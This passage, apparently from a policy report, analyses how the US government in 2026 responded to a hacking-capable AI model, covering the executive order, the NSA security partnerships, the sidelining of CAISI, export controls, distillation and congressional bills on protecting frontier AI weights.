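The first officials to react worried about banks and infrastructure. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, reports in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the model's abilities a "step function change" and met the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The next day, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

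Mythos also strengthened the case for protecting labs. Anthropic could keep the model from criminals only as long as nobody copied the weights. A thief would get the hacking ability without Anthropic's monitoring, and could use it against the banks and utilities Bessent was worried about, or against other labs. In March 2025, respondents had mostly described theft as a loss of investment and of the American lead over China, but a stolen copy of Mythos would be dangerous even if the thief never trained a model of its own.

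### What the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed

While the White House was still deciding how to respond, Rosen and Covino made ten recommendations in *After Mythos*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They wrote that most frontier companies were vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They estimated that China's AI industry was seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a successful theft could save a Chinese developer more than half a year.

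Their most concrete new idea was a small "secure inference pilot", in which defense and intelligence agencies, CAISI and industry would run a trained model under advanced protection to test whether the measures worked and what they cost. Inference is a good place to start because a few well-guarded servers can run a model, while training one takes a huge cluster. It is also a hard test of security, since the servers have to answer requests from outside. But the pilot would not show whether researchers could still train new models under the same restrictions, and training is probably the work that the restrictions would slow most.

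Rosen and Covino also wanted the NSA's AI Security Center to offer voluntary threat detection and analysis to frontier developers, data centers and anyone else who stores frontier weights. The NSA could look for methods used by the foreign intelligence services it already tracks, including some methods that commercial security firms have never seen. Customers abroad might object to an American intelligence agency seeing a lab's network traffic.

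Most of their proposals on protecting developers and gathering intelligence had precursors in March 2025.

| Proposal in *After Mythos* | Similar requests in March 2025 | What was new in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work on standards for high-security AI data centers | Anthropic, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | The memo does not name SL4 or SL5 |
| Research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware | Google and TechNet on confidential computing; Institute for Progress on tamper-resistant enclosures | Little |
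| Secure inference pilot | Institute for Progress, for an SL4 training cluster | Much smaller, and for finished models only |
| Voluntary threat detection by the NSA | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for a trial based on Energy Department or CISA programs | A different agency, with more foreign intelligence of its own |
| Foreign AI as a top intelligence priority | Anthropic | Warning signs tied to planned responses, such as tighter export controls |
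| Channels for sending threat intelligence to industry | Anthropic, OpenAI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and others | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the central hub |

The repeated proposals partly reflect gaps in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for data center standards only for government use and left out confidential computing.

In the memo's separate requests on testing, Rosen and Covino wanted Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year. They also wanted CAISI to negotiate access to models that companies use internally and may never release, since these are often more capable than any model on sale. That recommendation's heading mentions "commercial security protocols" around internal models, but the only action listed under it is testing the models.

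### The executive order of June 2

Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May. The draft would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, but he postponed it hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported. The version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), lays down how the voluntary review is to work:

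1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing belongs in that category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
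4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of improving security at critical infrastructure.

The order expressly bars using this section to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. It bases the designation on hacking ability alone, so the review would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

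The order's stated policy is to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the sections that follow gives an agency the task of securing AI companies. Two measures that protect everyone who uses software would also help labs somewhat. In a planned clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the Treasury, other agencies and industry would find flaws and distribute fixes. The Justice Department was also to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including a lab's computers.

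The only term specific to frontier models makes the government's access during the review subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements address the risk that a spy might target the testers instead of the lab, which the Institute for Progress had left unaddressed when it proposed giving AISI unreleased weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the same concern about the finished order, noting that federal systems full of model details and threat data could attract attackers. The clause covers only the government's access, so developers can still decide how to secure their own servers.

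Designating a model as a covered frontier model therefore doesn't change how securely the lab must store it. METR had proposed in 2025 that a worrying test result should trigger stronger protection, and Mythos was a good opportunity to adopt this. Under the order, the NSA could conclude that a model was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and the lab could still keep the model's weights on a network that a criminal group could get into.

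The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order provided no new money and that developers could decline to take part. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

### The security memorandum of June 5

Three days later, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had made protecting the AI industry federal policy. Most of the new text is about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, but one paragraph directly addresses developers' security.

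It gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The work was to go through the NSA's AI Security Center, and its purpose was to help secure the most advanced American AI. The paragraph lists what the partnerships may include, and most of the items answer something from March 2025:

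- Sharing threat intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and several policy groups had wanted.
- Help with vetting staff. This is related to the faster clearances that Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for, but a lab could get help checking a job applicant's background without anyone being allowed to read classified warnings.
- Joint "AI red-team exercises". METR and Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed government teams that would try to break into labs. The phrase could mean that, or it could mean attempts to trick a model.
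- Security research that companies cannot do alone, as Google had suggested.
- Better physical and cyber security at data centers, along with technical support like that given to defense contractors.

The memorandum improves on the AI Action Plan, whose equivalent action was a single sentence telling agencies to collaborate with developers. It sets a deadline, names methods and sends the work through one office. The paragraph leaves out CAISI and Homeland Security, which the plan had put among the lead agencies. Their absence may do little harm, because the companies RAND interviewed complained that too many agencies were involved, and the NSA knows more about foreign intelligence services than either.

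The partnerships are still voluntary, so a lab that preferred not to let the NSA look at its defenses could stay out. They "may" include the listed measures, so the agencies could comply by doing only one or two of them. Labs that take part don't have to meet any particular security level. The agencies also have no duty to publish anything about the partnerships, which makes sense for classified work but makes it hard for outsiders to find out which labs joined or what help they received.

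The memorandum is firmer in protecting the government's own interests as a customer. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to switch off or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on unless the government approves. The memorandum also directs agencies to agree on baseline security practices for AI in national security work. Section 1513 of the defense act, which Congress had passed six months earlier, remained the clearer route to binding security requirements for a contractor's model weights.

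The memorandum required the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign rivals' AI technology, as the plan had done. It added a strategy for sharing the findings with allies, which Anthropic had wanted and the plan had omitted. AI companies were again not among the recipients.

### CAISI loses ground

The two June directives gave CAISI little role, even though it held the testing agreements. The order requires only consultation with NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and the memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department. Horizon wrote that this surprised some people, and that OpenAI and others had argued for keeping the testing in a civilian agency.

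According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, without explaining why.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the best-known limit on June 9. Citing unnamed sources, it said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could apparently keep testing models but not publish the results. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the head of OSTP on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish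 where possible and saying its research helped American developers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

The pause was still in force five months later. By then the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader.

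CAISI's decline was a serious setback for testing. Companies and researchers lost an independent source of information on what new models could do, and developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an office whose reporting lines are unclear. The decline had less effect on lab security, since CAISI had never done much of that work. It matters there mainly because the plan called for NIST and CAISI to help write the data center standards, and they were the participants most likely to produce an unclassified version that an ordinary company could use.

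### Export controls and the unpublished framework

On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed any mandatory approval. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. They stayed offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

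Export controls of this kind determine who may use a model. They do not make the servers that hold its weights harder to break into, and they would not affect a foreign intelligence service that had already copied the model.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

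The administration finished the voluntary framework for covered frontier models in early August but did not publish it. Tucker (2026) wrote on August 7 in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found on September 10 that they still were. In October the White House launched a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, welcomed the task force's aim of finding new security threats but argued that the government had to work with others to achieve it.

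Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 13 article for Lawfare (Conner, 2026). He wrote that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen the framework, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for testing abroad, because American developers also work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

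Conner had made the fuller case in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that the government's steps together created a license, though no single step did. The government had shown it could take a company's best models off the market, the next company to launch one had accepted a delay, and officials decided when the delay would end. He also argued that a secret standard invites favoritism, since a president could give political allies early access or delay a company he disliked while a competitor went ahead. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review.

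The argument is persuasive about incentives. OpenAI's own explanation shows that it changed a launch because the government asked, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The evidence that refusal would bring punishment is weaker, because it rests on one use of export controls against a company already in a legal fight with the Defense Department. The order itself gives officials no power to forbid a release, so "licensing" describes the pressure on companies better than it describes the law.

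Even if the government did require a license to release a model, that license would not in itself govern how the developer stores the weights. A government that can delay a release could use that power to demand better protection for the weights. The unpublished framework may contain such a term, though the order does not call for one. A review can also increase the risk of theft, because it lengthens the time in which a model is new and unavailable to rivals, and because more people handle the model.

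### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through a method called distillation. The rival sends the model a great many questions, as a customer would, perhaps through thousands of accounts. It then uses the answers to train its own model to respond similarly to similar questions. American developers have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models.

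Measures against weight theft barely affect distillation. Confidential computing keeps anyone from reading the weights, but a distiller does not need to read them. Screening employees does not stop outsiders from copying the model. RAND's scale includes limits on how fast data can leave the servers, which work against weight theft because weights run to terabytes. Useful answers take up far less space, and the lab has to send them out because they are what it sells.

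To limit distillation, a lab can verify its customers' identities, look for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, and show less of a model's reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences honest users. Cooperation among labs would probably help most, because a distiller that one company blocks can move to another. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for channels to report misuse by foreign actors suits this problem well. The June memorandum lists "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats that the NSA's partnerships should address.

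Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. If rivals can learn a lot this way, even excellent protection of weights would preserve less of the American lead than the 2025 submissions assumed. Protecting weights would still matter for unreleased models, where theft is the main danger because outsiders cannot query the models to distill them. Distillation is also an imperfect way to copy a model that is far ahead, because the distiller learns only from answers to the questions it thinks to ask.

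### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers also proposed legislation on frontier AI. In August Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, called the recently introduced FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with some of the problems he had described. In July the Congressional Research Service discussed two other proposals, neither of which was law at the time. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, and for security testing of frontier models.

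Both proposals the service discussed concern testing models. Security testing often means trying to trick a model or get around its restrictions, though it could also cover a lab's networks and staff.

Mandatory evaluation before deployment could also help protect model weights if evaluators had to check how well the developer secured them. But a lab might never have to submit its most capable model, the one a foreign intelligence service would most want, if it kept that model for internal use.

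### A call for presidential action

On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on Just Security, that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Their position differs from the AI Action Plan, under which agencies were to enable the private sector to protect itself. It also differs from that of the Institute for Security and Technology, which in March 2025 wanted federal help in preparing for SL5 but would have let each lab decide when to deploy it.

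The closest match among the 2025 submissions is the Institute for Progress's, which described weak security as a market failure that no lab could fix alone. CNAS also asked the government to raise security requirements for labs and data centers, but wanted it to work with the private sector to do so. Mythos strengthened the market-failure argument because the public would now bear more of the harm from a theft.

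Feldman and his coauthors addressed the president, who can grant several of the 2025 requests without Congress, including faster clearances, tests of a lab's defenses, and security conditions in federal contracts and leases. But presidential directives are easy to undo. Biden's memorandum on protecting the AI industry lasted less than 20 months before Trump replaced it.
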